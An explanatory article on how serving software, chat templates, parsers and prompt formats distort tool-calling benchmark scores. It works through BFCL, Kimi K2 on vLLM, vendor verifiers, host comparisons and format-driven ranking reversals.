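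Huanzhi Mao, one of BFCL's developers, replied that this was deliberate. A server can build the prompt from messages and tools, or the evaluator can build the string and send it. If the string is right, the model receives the same input and should behave the same way. BFCL sends the string because this gives the evaluator full control. Mao printed one of BFCL's prompts and said that its structure matched the function-calling example in Meta's documentation. On the low scores, Mao said that Llama often gave arguments the wrong type in function-calling mode, such as a string for an integer, and did so far less in prompting mode. Mao added that function-calling mode doesn't always score higher for commercial models either. OpenAI's o1 ranked 6th with prompting and 36th with function calling.

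Aktsvigun then reran the 8B model on part of the benchmark, this time passing the functions through the `tools` field:

| Python questions outside the live set | Leaderboard, function-calling mode | Aktsvigun's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Parallel | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Parallel multiple | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Simple, graded by running the call | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| Multiple, graded by running the call | 58.0% | 84.0% |
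| Parallel, graded by running the call | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Parallel multiple, graded by running the call | 30.0% | 40.0% |

Six of the seven scores rose by at least 10 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the rerun doesn't isolate the cause. Aktsvigun wasn't sure of having changed every part of the benchmark correctly, and the output was labeled as the prompting-mode entry, so it isn't clear which instructions the model received along with the tools. Mao reported that the 8B model scored 93.5% on the "multiple" questions in prompting mode, 39.5 points higher than in function-calling mode. The rerun closed only 10 points of that gap.

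The exchange shows that a missing `tools` field is not a bug in itself, because only the sequence of tokens that reaches the model matters, and a handler can write the right one by hand. It also shows that function-calling mode does not necessarily score higher.

Mao showed that BFCL's string resembled an example in Meta's documentation, but that doesn't settle whether the string was right. Documentation can differ from what a model saw in training, as the inconsistencies in OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss showed. The direct test would have been to run Meta's template on the same questions and compare its tokens with BFCL's before running the model. Nobody in the thread had posted such a comparison by early January 2025.

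The two prompts that Aktsvigun posted differ in their instructions as well as their notation. The function-calling prompt specifies "a JSON for a function call", in the singular. The prompting-mode prompt allows one or more calls and includes instructions for cases where no function fits or the user has left out a required value. A model that follows the first prompt literally will write one call where a parallel question needs several. Mao's example was a parallel question, about a calculation to be done for 4 seconds and then for 10. The instructions may therefore account for some of the difference between the two modes.

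Llama's type errors don't show that it was bad at choosing tools or values. It mostly got the types right in Python-style notation, so it could evidently tell which arguments were numbers. A handler that converted values according to the schema, as Hugging Face's newer parser does, would have removed many of these errors, but they would still matter in a program that doesn't convert values.

### BFCL in 2026

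Berkeley's Gorilla project maintains BFCL, which is now in its fourth version and had a software release in March 2026. The benchmark still keeps its handlers separate from its grader. The project's documentation, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describes separate commands for generating and scoring replies, so an evaluator can correct a decoder and rescore the saved replies. Other options rerun only chosen questions or log the full input for inspection.

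Such repairs are a normal part of maintaining the benchmark. Gorilla's release notes from January 2025 list fixes to decoding in the handler for Nvidia's models, to the Llama handler, and to the prompt format for GLM. A model's place on the leaderboard could therefore change because someone had corrected its handler or prompt format.

Matching single calls now counts for less of the total. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* gives the weights:

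```
overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination
```

The agentic part covers web search and memory. The live part uses questions from users, and the hallucination part tests whether a model refrains from calling functions that don't fit. Version 4 also added a format sensitivity test. EvalScope lists 5,106 questions in its copy, none of them from the old categories that graded single calls by running them. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port for the Inspect evaluation framework, keeps those categories, including a question about the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a loaded die.

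Researchers still use BFCL, though often only in part. *Small agents should know what their tools do* ran 4,441 of its questions, leaving out web search and memory, and used the official handler for each model. The overall score from a partial run can be misleading because BFCL's summary counts every skipped category as zero.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues in which BFCL v4's evaluator disagreed with human judges 20% of the time. That figure applies to a mode in which a language model does the grading, not to syntax-tree matching. But a fixed rule repeats any mistake in the reference answers every time.

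### When no handler exists

Each new notation needs its own handler, and software needs a fallback until someone writes one. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, has both. Its *Function Calling* documentation lists native handlers for the formats of Llama 3, Hermes, Mistral Nemo, DeepSeek R1 and several others. If the program doesn't recognise a model's template, it uses a generic handler with one common format for all such models. According to the documentation, this may use more tokens and be less efficient than the native format.

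The generic handler makes tool calling available for nearly any model on the day it is released. But in an evaluation, some models then use the notation they learned while others use a substitute, and the only sign of this may be a line in the server's log that reads "Chat format: Generic".

llama.cpp chooses a handler based on the template, so the same model can get either a native handler or the generic one. Hermes 2 Pro gets its native handler with its tool-use template and the generic one with its default template. Mistral Large from July 2024 gets a native handler, but the November version gets the generic one, so comparing the two through llama.cpp would change both the model and the format. The server also disables parallel tool calls by default, even for models that support them, so an evaluator has to enable them before asking questions that need several calls.

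BFCL has no automatic fallback of this sort, so a person has to pick or write the handler. Google's FunctionGemma, for example, uses special control tokens to mark where a function declaration or a call begins, and another to mark off text values. In *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*, a post on Google's developer forum, Filip_Fan asked how to reproduce the published results. The reply was that this takes a custom handler, that the published figures (about 61.6% on BFCL's simple questions) relied on a specific prompt template, and that no official version of BFCL with such a handler was public.

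The syntax is documented, so writing a handler is feasible. But if someone's own handler gives 55%, below the published score, they can't easily tell whether the published score was too high or their code misses some tool calls. They could find out in an afternoon if they had the handler used for the published score.

### Strict and lenient parsing

Every handler's author has to decide how far a reply may depart from the expected form. A strict parser accepts only the exact notation. *Notation Matters*, a May 2026 comparison of data formats, adapted BFCL's prompting mode to use strict parsing, so the model's entire response has to be a valid document in the chosen format.

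Strict parsing can reject a correct answer for a trivial reason. If a model writes "Here is the call you need:" before a correct call to `get_forecast`, the added sentence makes the response invalid, and it scores zero. BFCL's prompting mode tells models to write only the calls, so a zero there at least reflects a failure to follow instructions.

A lenient parser accepts calls in several forms. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses BFCL questions with a checker that accepts Python-style calls, JSON objects or lists, answers in tags, and answers in the boxed style common in mathematics. The checker then converts numbers to a standard form and sorts calls whose order doesn't matter. The paper's prompt specifies one call per line. Two calls written that way could pass this checker, but the parser in Meta's port of BFCL would reject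 them because it deletes the line break and finds no comma between them.

A lenient parser may record a call the model didn't make. Suppose the model replies, "I could run `get_forecast(location="Paris, France", days=3)`, but do you mean Paris in Texas?" A parser that searches the whole reply for call syntax would record a call, although the model was asking a question before making one. This would give the model credit for an action it never took on an ordinary item, and mark a good answer as a failure on an item that tests whether the model notices missing information.

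Strict parsing can raise scores as well as lower them. On irrelevance questions, Llama Stack's version of the scorer treats a reply it can't decode as one without a call, which is the right answer. A model that calls an unsuitable function in broken syntax therefore gets full marks. EvalScope's copy of version 4 has 1,124 irrelevance questions, more than a fifth of the total. If version 4 scores them by the same rule, a handler that couldn't read any calls would still give its model a perfect hallucination score, worth 10 points out of 100 overall.

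## How can a correct tool call be recorded as a failure?

Moonshot AI's own service for its open model Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on 4,000 test requests. An engineer who ran the published model on vLLM with the same requests got 218. On vLLM's blog, the engineer attributes most of the gap to three software faults.

| Result | Official service | vLLM at first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that ended in a text reply | 2,679 | 3,705 |
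| Requests that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 |
| Other endings | 35 | 44 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 |

The vLLM run had 1,068 fewer valid calls, but it logged only 30 invalid ones. Nearly all the missing calls were recorded as ordinary text replies, so someone who saw only these totals would conclude that the model rarely chose to use a tool.

### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

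The most damaging fault was that vLLM's prompts lacked the generation prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They ended right after the user's message, so Kimi K2 continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting its own reply, and rarely made a tool call.

The engineer found this by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a simpler endpoint that only continues text. Most of the failures disappeared. The model and the engine were the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

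Kimi's template function accepted an option called `add_generation_prompt`, but only through Python's catch-all for extra arguments. For security, vLLM passes only the options that a function declares by name, so it dropped this one without an error. Moonshot fixed the problem by declaring the option, and the engineer proposed that vLLM also pass standard options through the catch-all.

With that solved, failures remained in conversations that already contained tool calls. When a model calls a tool without any accompanying text, the content of its message is an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string into a list with one empty text item, its internal form for content. Kimi's template expected a string and wrote the list into the prompt literally (words in capitals stand for markers):

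```
correct   ASSISTANT CALLS ...
faulty    ASSISTANT [{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}] CALLS ...
```

A benchmark of single questions would not have exposed this fault, because its prompts contain no earlier calls. Moonshot changed the template to check which form the content has.

vLLM's parser also had a bug in how it extracted tool names from Kimi K2's calls. Kimi K2 gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, made up of a fixed prefix, the tool's name and a number. The parser split the identifier at the dot, then split the second piece at the colon to get the name. But the model sometimes left out the prefix and wrote `search:2`. Without a dot there was no second piece, so the code raised an error and vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the tool and arguments were right.

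Kimi K2 left out the `functions.` prefix because it was copying earlier identifiers in its history. Language models tend to continue patterns that recur in the preceding text. Training had taught Kimi K2 to write the prefix, but if the conversation already contains `search:0` and `search:1`, then `search:2` is a natural next identifier. Once the harness adds that call to the history, the model has another example to copy.

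Moonshot AI's official API generated the short identifiers, according to the documentation of the company's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the test set used here. That API also renames every past identifier before the model reads it, so its users never ran into the problem. An evaluator who saved a conversation from the official API and replayed it on another server would have given the model the uncorrected identifiers. Moonshot has since added the prefix to the histories in its test set, and it advises hosts to do the same.

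The engineer doesn't report a score after each repair, so it's unclear how much each fault contributed. The faults also interacted, because the model wrote fewer short identifiers once its prompts were correct.

### The errors that remained

According to the article's table, the model on vLLM attempted 1,325 calls after the repairs, of which 1,007 were valid and 318 were not. The article's text instead gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, which add up to 1,287 and so probably come from another run. Moonshot's published results of 15 November 2025 match the table.

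The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't declare, such as `img_gen`, an image generator that appeared only earlier in the conversation. These calls are the model's errors, and the parser correctly passed them on. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, so its record of zero invalid calls reflects both the model and this safeguard. The article doesn't report how many of the 318 errors were of this kind.

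Two common measures would have given a false picture of the repairs. After the repairs, 3,997 of 4,000 requests completed, but the outcomes of the broken run also add up to 3,997, so a monitor that counted completed requests would have shown no change. The share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% (218 of 248) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325), although the number of valid calls more than quadrupled.

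### How Moonshot checks other hosts

Moonshot built the K2 Vendor Verifier because users reported uneven tool calling among the companies that host Kimi K2. It sends each host the same 4,000 requests, half of which are public, and compares the replies with those of the official service. One example in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a port of the test, contains a long conversation about wallpaper images, along with definitions of a search tool and a tool that fetches web pages. The example also records that the official service replied in text, so a host that calls a tool at that point doesn't match the official service.

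The main score measures how often the two agree on when to call a tool. A true positive (TP) is a request on which both call one. A false positive (FP) is a request on which only the host does, and a false negative (FN) is one on which only the official service does. The article gives vLLM's precision as 81.96% and its recall as 85.24%. Moonshot's table lists 1,274 calls by the official service in that round, and both percentages fit 1,086 shared calls:

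```
precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 1,086 / 1,325 = 81.96%
recall    = TP / (TP + FN) = 1,086 / 1,274 = 85.24%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524)
   = 83.57%
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A host that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would have 100% recall but 32% precision. Their ordinary average would be 66%, but the F1 would be 48%.

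Even the official service doesn't reproduce its own decisions exactly, because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot AI reran it several times, its F1 averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80% for this version of the model. At 83.57%, the repaired vLLM matched the official service about as closely as the official service's own runs matched each other. The broken run could not have scored above 32% against the original 1,286 calls, even if all 248 of its attempts had been on the right requests.

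The second score, schema accuracy, is the share of attempted calls that fit the definitions of the declared tools. For the repaired vLLM, it is 1,007 of 1,325 calls, or 76.00%.

Neither score checks whether a call was a good idea. F1 counts the official service's decision as correct, so a host loses points for skipping a search that the official service made needlessly. It also ignores which tool the model called. Schema accuracy checks only the form of the arguments, so a call for London's forecast passes even if the user asked about Paris. Both scores measure fidelity to a reference deployment. *DiFR* (2025), an audit of companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, notes that a departure from the reference can come from degraded inference but also from a harmless choice, such as a different chat template.

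A verifier from MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, addresses part of this problem. It uses Moonshot's F1 score but also labels each test case with whether a tool call is expected, so MiniMax's own deployment can also be marked wrong. In June 2026, its deployment of the M3 model matched 98.8% of the labels. The verifier also tests whether the model can recall the order of a tool's parameters, because some hosts sort them alphabetically, which MiniMax warns can impair the model's understanding of complex tools.

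Moonshot replaced its verifier with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside the Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reported poor benchmark scores were caused by wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how the model picks each token. Subtler differences between hosts remained after Moonshot enforced the right settings on its own API. The new verifier keeps the tool-call test and adds image tests, a private coding test and a mathematics test with long answers, which reveal memory bugs and losses from compressed weights that don't show up in short answers. The full workflow took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

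A host must first pass a check of its settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version in which each request asks the model to reply "OK" and sets at most one parameter. The host should accept the standard values and refuse the others, because a host that accepts a wrong temperature may return worse answers without anyone noticing.

### One model on many hosts

Moonshot AI's results from November 2025 show how much tool calling can vary between deployments of one model, here Kimi K2 0905:

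| Deployment | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

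Groq's calls were all valid, but its deployment differed from the official service in when it called tools. Together matched the official service more closely on when to call tools, but not all its calls were valid. SGLang, another open-source serving program, scored between 72% and 76% on schema accuracy, as did vLLM and four commercial hosts. The similar scores suggest a common cause, plausibly calls to undeclared tools. On the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, the host Chutes attempted 3,657 calls, compared with 1,958 for the official service.

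Later results for other models are often closer to the official service's. In February 2026, MiniMax tested six routes to its M2.5 model through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. All six had an F1 of about 99% against the official service. (MiniMax and Moonshot use different requests, so their F1 scores aren't comparable.) The host SiliconFlow had a higher rate of valid calls than the official service, 98.7% to 97.3%. But a month earlier, with M2.1, the host GMI Cloud completed only 84% of requests and had an F1 of 81%.

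Since August 2025, OpenRouter has checked whether each tool call in real use is valid JSON, names a tool from the request and fits that tool's schema (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*). In March 2026 it began steering requests with tools away from hosts that performed unusually badly. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that error rates fell from about 8% to around 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. OpenRouter sells this routing, and the requests before and after the change were not identical, but a drop from 8% to 1% is large for a change of host alone.

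Oliva names parsers as a more common cause of these differences than quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. People often blame quantization, but Oliva found no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls. The differences are largest just after a model's release, because the serving software still needs patches for the new format. Many people run their first evaluations then, so early scores for an open model are the most suspect.

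gpt-oss-120b followed this course in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes tests by the company Artificial Analysis on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon's was 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's 80.0% and CompactifAI's 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested level of reasoning and used the medium level for everyone. Within days Azure had fixed this and reached 93.3%. By September the spread between hosts had narrowed considerably, according to Clark.

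The AIME results don't measure tool calls, but Azure's fault resembles the one that hid Kimi K2's generation prompt because in both cases a server dropped a setting without reporting an error. Deliberate software choices can also affect scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the inference engine changed one small reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 16.6 percentage points. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts also differ in context length, supported protocols and error messages.

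### A score of zero for correct calls

In Moonshot's tests, a faulty deployment still produced some valid calls, but Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found a configuration that produced none. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on vLLM with the Hermes format, which general guidance for the Qwen2.5 family recommends. Switching to a template and parser written for the Coder model raised the official score on 100 simple BFCL questions from 0.00 to 0.96, and the score on a sample of multi-turn tasks from 0.00 to 0.19.

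Wang and Sang then tested every combination of template and parser on the 200 opening requests and counted the replies in which the server found a call:

| | General Qwen2.5 template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Coder parser | 0 | 196 |

An engineer who replaced only the parser or only the template would have seen no improvement and might have undone the change.

In the original configuration, 166 of the 200 replies marked as failures contained a recognisable call in JSON. Wang and Sang used a new program to extract the JSON from the saved replies to the 100 simple questions, without running the model again. The program recovered 97 calls, and 92 of them passed BFCL's official checker, so the model had answered at least 92 of the 100 questions correctly despite its score of zero.

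The mismatch also hid how tool use varied with model size. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder a set of programming problems and a tool for running tests. The server reported no calls from any of them, but in the raw output, the share of replies with an apparent call rose from 0% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. An automatic classifier identified these replies, and in a checked sample, about 90% of those it flagged contained real calls.

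Restoring lost calls doesn't guarantee better results. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the matching template and parser raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, an increase that could be due to chance.

### When the model never ran

A model can also score zero without receiving the question. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) served small models with Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. Ollama checks a setting in each model's template before it accepts a request with tools, and it refused such requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3. After retrying, the harness logged "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as if it were the model's response. Counting tool calls in the log would then give these models a tool-call rate of 0%.

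Tang and Zheng sent the same request to two small models on llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang, using the same weights each time. Both models replied on llama.cpp. vLLM in its default configuration rejected the request because no parser was set. SGLang accepted the request but returned any tool call as text. The outcome therefore depended on the software and its settings, although Tang and Zheng tested only these two models on vLLM and SGLang.

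gpt-oss had quieter faults at launch. Besides the template's departures from OpenAI's guide, users on OpenAI's model page found other problems. The settings file didn't list the marker that ends a tool call among the signals to stop, so the model kept writing after a complete call. The template also read only the first call in each past message, which means that a history with two parallel calls would lose one of them. One user passed the name of a built-in tool as text instead of as a list, and the template produced an empty heading for tools, again without an error.

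### Separating parser faults from model behaviour

NVIDIA counted software faults and model errors separately in a test of Dynamo, its system for serving models. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) covers seven models on 5 June 2026 and compares the released version of Dynamo with the development version. A software fault is, for instance, a call that arrives as raw text or a request that times out. Everything else, including unclear cases, counts as "other":

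| Model | Dynamo 1.2.0: failures | Software / other | Development version: failures | Software / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 / 1 | 2 of 36 | 0 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 / 0 | 3 of 48 | 3 / 0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 / 6 | 4 of 46 | 2 / 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 / 0 | 2 of 46 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 | 1 / 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 |
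| gpt-oss-120b | 14 of 48 | 2 / 12 | 14 of 48 | 2 / 12 |

Kimi K2.6 had the most failures of the seven models in version 1.2.0, but 18 of its 22 failures were parsing or interface faults and three were timeouts. In many of the 18, Dynamo had filed the tool call under the model's reasoning. In the development version, Kimi K2.6 failed only two tests, both on a task where it asked for clarification instead of searching. gpt-oss-120b failed 14 tests in both versions, mostly for reasons outside Dynamo, such as making one call where the task needed several.

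The probe is small, and it often counts one scenario twice, once with streaming and once without. Still, the software caused 32 of the 51 failures in the released version. One fault remained for several models in the development version. The parser cut short or altered arguments that contained text resembling a marker, as can happen with vLLM's parser for Kimi K3.

A parser can also be tested without a model. keivenchang (2026), in *docs(parity): expand harness to all 19 Dynamo parser families*, fed identical text to the parsers of Dynamo, vLLM and SGLang. Where a vLLM or SGLang parser was available for comparison, its output matched Dynamo's in 203 cases and differed in 67. Many of the differences involved broken arguments, missing end markers or text around a call. The choice of serving software can therefore determine whether an untidy reply counts as a call, although the comparison doesn't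 show which parser was wrong, because it used Dynamo's output as the reference.

### Finding the fault

When the call rate is 0%, Tang and Zheng recommend checking whether the server refused the request, then whether it has the right parser, and only then blaming the model. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, suggests testing the server with a single request for the weather in Tokyo, with a weather tool attached, and looking at where the call appears in the response. If the call is in the text field, the server has failed to parse it. Wilson's company, LiveKit, makes software for voice agents, which sometimes read such calls aloud to the user.

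Wang and Sang provide a short program that makes a similar request and then repeats it with a setting that requires a tool call. The second request shows whether the server can return a call at all, but the server may use a different decoding method for it, so its success doesn't prove that ordinary requests work.

If the response is ambiguous, the evaluator needs the raw output. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* explains how to get it from Dynamo by requesting log probabilities, which come with the exact bytes of every token. Joining these bytes gives the text before parsing. For models with separate channels for reasoning and answers, this recovers only the answer, so the evaluator should also check the reasoning field for misplaced calls.

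| Fault | Visible symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The server refuses requests with tools | A 0% call rate, with the same error text in every reply | Check the HTTP status and log refusals separately |
| The prompt lacks the generation prompt | Plain text, often a continuation of the user's message | Apply the template separately, send the finished string and compare |
| The template writes a data structure into the prompt | Failures only in conversations with earlier calls | Print the full prompt for a history with an empty message |
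| The history has identifiers in the wrong form | Similar malformed identifiers in new calls | Rename the old identifiers and rerun |
| The parser is missing or doesn't fit the model | Call syntax in the text or reasoning field, and an empty list of calls | Read the raw output and parse it again |
| The template and parser both fail to fit the model | No calls, even after replacing one of them | Replace both together |
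| The end-of-call marker isn't a stop signal | Extra text after a complete call | Compare the stop signals with the marker that ends a call |
| An argument contains text that looks like a marker | A call with a shortened or altered argument | Request an argument with a marker in it and compare |
| The server ignores a setting | Plausible but lower scores | Send a forbidden value and see whether the server refuses it |
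| The model calls an undeclared tool | A well-formed call with an unknown name | Compare the name in the raw output with the tools in the request |

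## How much do scores and rankings move when only the format changes?

An evaluator who has fixed every software fault still has to choose a format. If a format lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Suppose two models score 80 and 74 in their native formats, and a shared format lowers both scores by 10 points, to 70 and 64. The first model still leads by 6.

The ranking is at risk when the costs differ:

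| | Native format | Common format | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| A's lead | 6 | −10 | |

Statisticians call the difference between the two costs an interaction:

```
interaction = (80 − 60) − (74 − 70) = 20 − 4 = 16
```

The interaction is also the amount by which A's lead falls, here 16 points, from 6 to −10. The order reverses whenever the interaction is larger than A's native lead, so a small interaction can reorder models that are a point or two apart on a leaderboard. The average drop in score, here 12 points, doesn't show whether the order changes, because two models that each lost 12 points would keep their order. Measuring an interaction requires testing at least two models in two formats, so a study of one model can measure only the drop in that model's score.

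Such reversals also happen without tools. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ranks 12 models on multiple-choice questions under many configurations. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 of them and Qwen3-14B in 8, and which of the two won depended mostly on the prompt template. Qwen3-14B won all six configurations that labelled the options with digits. Mixtral 8x7B ranked 11th in the reference configuration but first in one other configuration.

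### History, reasoning and system prompts

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects for tool calls in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They tested five open models on BFCL: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

They first measured how much scores vary by chance by running the benchmark with ten random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. Single-turn scores were fairly stable, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3%, because one different call early in a conversation can change everything after it. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a paper on training small models, reports a smaller spread of at most 1.6 percentage points between repeated runs of 240 multi-turn tasks, but it used fewer runs, and a range tends to grow with the number of runs. A two-point gap between two multi-turn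 runs could therefore easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of giving a model its conversation history. The native format keeps each message separate and passes it through the model's chat template. In the alternative, which some earlier research used, the harness writes the whole conversation into a single user message, so the model's own earlier calls appear as part of the user's text. Although the information was the same, all three Qwen models scored about 6–8% higher on multi-turn tasks with the native format.

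The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative or percentage points, which matters because the multi-turn scores are low. Qwen3-4B scores 22.7 with BFCL's default prompt. A relative gain of 6–8% would be less than 2 points, which is smaller than the variation between seeds and would be unlikely to look consistent across three models. The figures are therefore more likely percentage points. In that case, if 22.7 is the native score, the single-message score is about 15 to 17, and the model loses between a quarter and just over a third of its successes.

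Liu and colleagues conclude that leaderboard rankings are unreliable without strict standardisation. Their history experiment is stronger evidence that scores are unreliable than that rankings are, because if three models each gain between 6 and 8 points, the gap between any two of them changes by at most about 2 points.

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history is more likely to affect a ranking, because it added about 2–5 points for reasoning models and can't help models that write no reasoning. It also suggests that the native format isn't always best, since Qwen3's own template deletes reasoning from before the latest user message, and keeping that reasoning improved the score.

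The largest change came from the system prompt. Liu and colleagues added four instructions to BFCL's default, for example to check each tool's constraints and to retry after an error. They also tested two intermediate versions on Qwen3-4B, with one run each:

| System prompt | Average input length, tokens | BFCL multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, written twice | 452 | 23.6 |
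| With two new instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| With all four | 448 | 37.5 |

Averaged over three seeds, the full prompt raised the score from 22.7 to 37.2. Length doesn't explain the gain, because writing the default twice had almost no effect. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39.4, adding only 2.2 points to the 14.5 gained from a few lines of text.

But the two prompts also differ in format, so some of the 14.5 points may come from the notation. BFCL's default prompt requires the model to output only Python-style calls. The new prompt requires JSON inside tool-call tags, which is Qwen3's native notation, and a short summary when the model has finished. None of the four versions changes the notation alone, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. That would take a run combining BFCL's default instructions with the native tags.

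A prompt change like this can move a model past its competitors if only that model receives it. Liu and colleagues compare Qwen3-4B with scores from the official leaderboard, where Grok 4 has 33.9 on multi-turn tasks and GPT-4.1 has 38.9. Qwen3-4B is 11 points behind Grok 4 with the default prompt and 3 points ahead with the new one, which Grok 4 never received.

In the same table, Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scores 53.2 on single-turn questions, while Qwen3-4B scores 83.9 with the default prompt. The paper doesn't discuss this gap, which looks more like an effect of the format than a difference in ability.

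### Whether the model calls at all

A prompt can also change how often a model uses its tools. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied how this affects comparisons between models. They gave six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, questions about molecules, graphs, sheet music, financial tables and mathematics. Each question came in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. For many pairs of models, tools increased the effect of wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had expected tools to halve it, since a program returns the same answer however someone phrases the question.

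To find out why, they ran the same questions under matched conditions:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| First-token read | The harness takes the likeliest option letter at the start of the reply |
| Fixed readout | The prompt ends with an answer line, and the harness reads the letter there |
| Reasoning | The model writes freely before the answer line |
| Supplied report | The prompt already contains the tool's result, so the model needs no call |
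| Plain-text tools | The model writes a line starting with CALL, and the harness adds a line with the result |
| Constant tools | As with plain-text tools, but every tool answers "no information" |
| Forced call | The harness refuses an answer without a call once |
| Native interface | The same tools, but in the model's native format (three models only) |

For two models *a* and *b*, they calculated the difference in accuracy under each wording *w*, and then the range of that difference:

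```
D(w)   = accuracy of a under w − accuracy of b under w
spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w)
```

A wording that lowers both models' scores by the same amount leaves D unchanged. With only two wordings, the spread in D would equal the size of the interaction in the invented example above.

On molecule questions, the median spread was 0.17 with plain-text tools and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tool's report. The information was the same, so the difference came from having to call the tool. For example, when asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

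Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separate how often a model calls from how well it does when it calls. If *c* is the share of questions on which the model makes at least one call, then

```
accuracy = c × (accuracy with a call) + (1 − c) × (accuracy without a call)
```

Here is an invented model under two wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a call | 0.90 | 0.50 |
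| Accuracy with a call | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy without a call | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Accuracy falls by 0.21. To find how much of this comes from calling less often, multiply the change in call frequency by the average advantage of a call, which is 0.40 under wording 1 and 0.50 under wording 2:

```
call-frequency part = (0.50 − 0.90) × (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = −0.18
remaining part      = −0.21 − (−0.18)                   = −0.03
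```

So 0.18 of the drop comes from fewer calls and 0.03 from worse answers without a call. If a rival scores 0.80 under both wordings, the model leads by 0.06 under wording 1 and trails by 0.15 under wording 2, even though its accuracy when it uses the tool is the same under both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare each wording with a pooled average over all five, but the arithmetic is the same. The split doesn't prove what caused the drop, because a model may call the tool for different kinds of questions from those it answers alone.

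In the real molecule data, models were right 97–100% of the time when they called a tool, and call frequency accounted for about 94% of the variation in the differences between models. A further test supports a causal reading. When half the tool reports were wrong, the models called tools as often as before, but tools no longer widened the spread between models, as the formula predicts if calling stops being an advantage.

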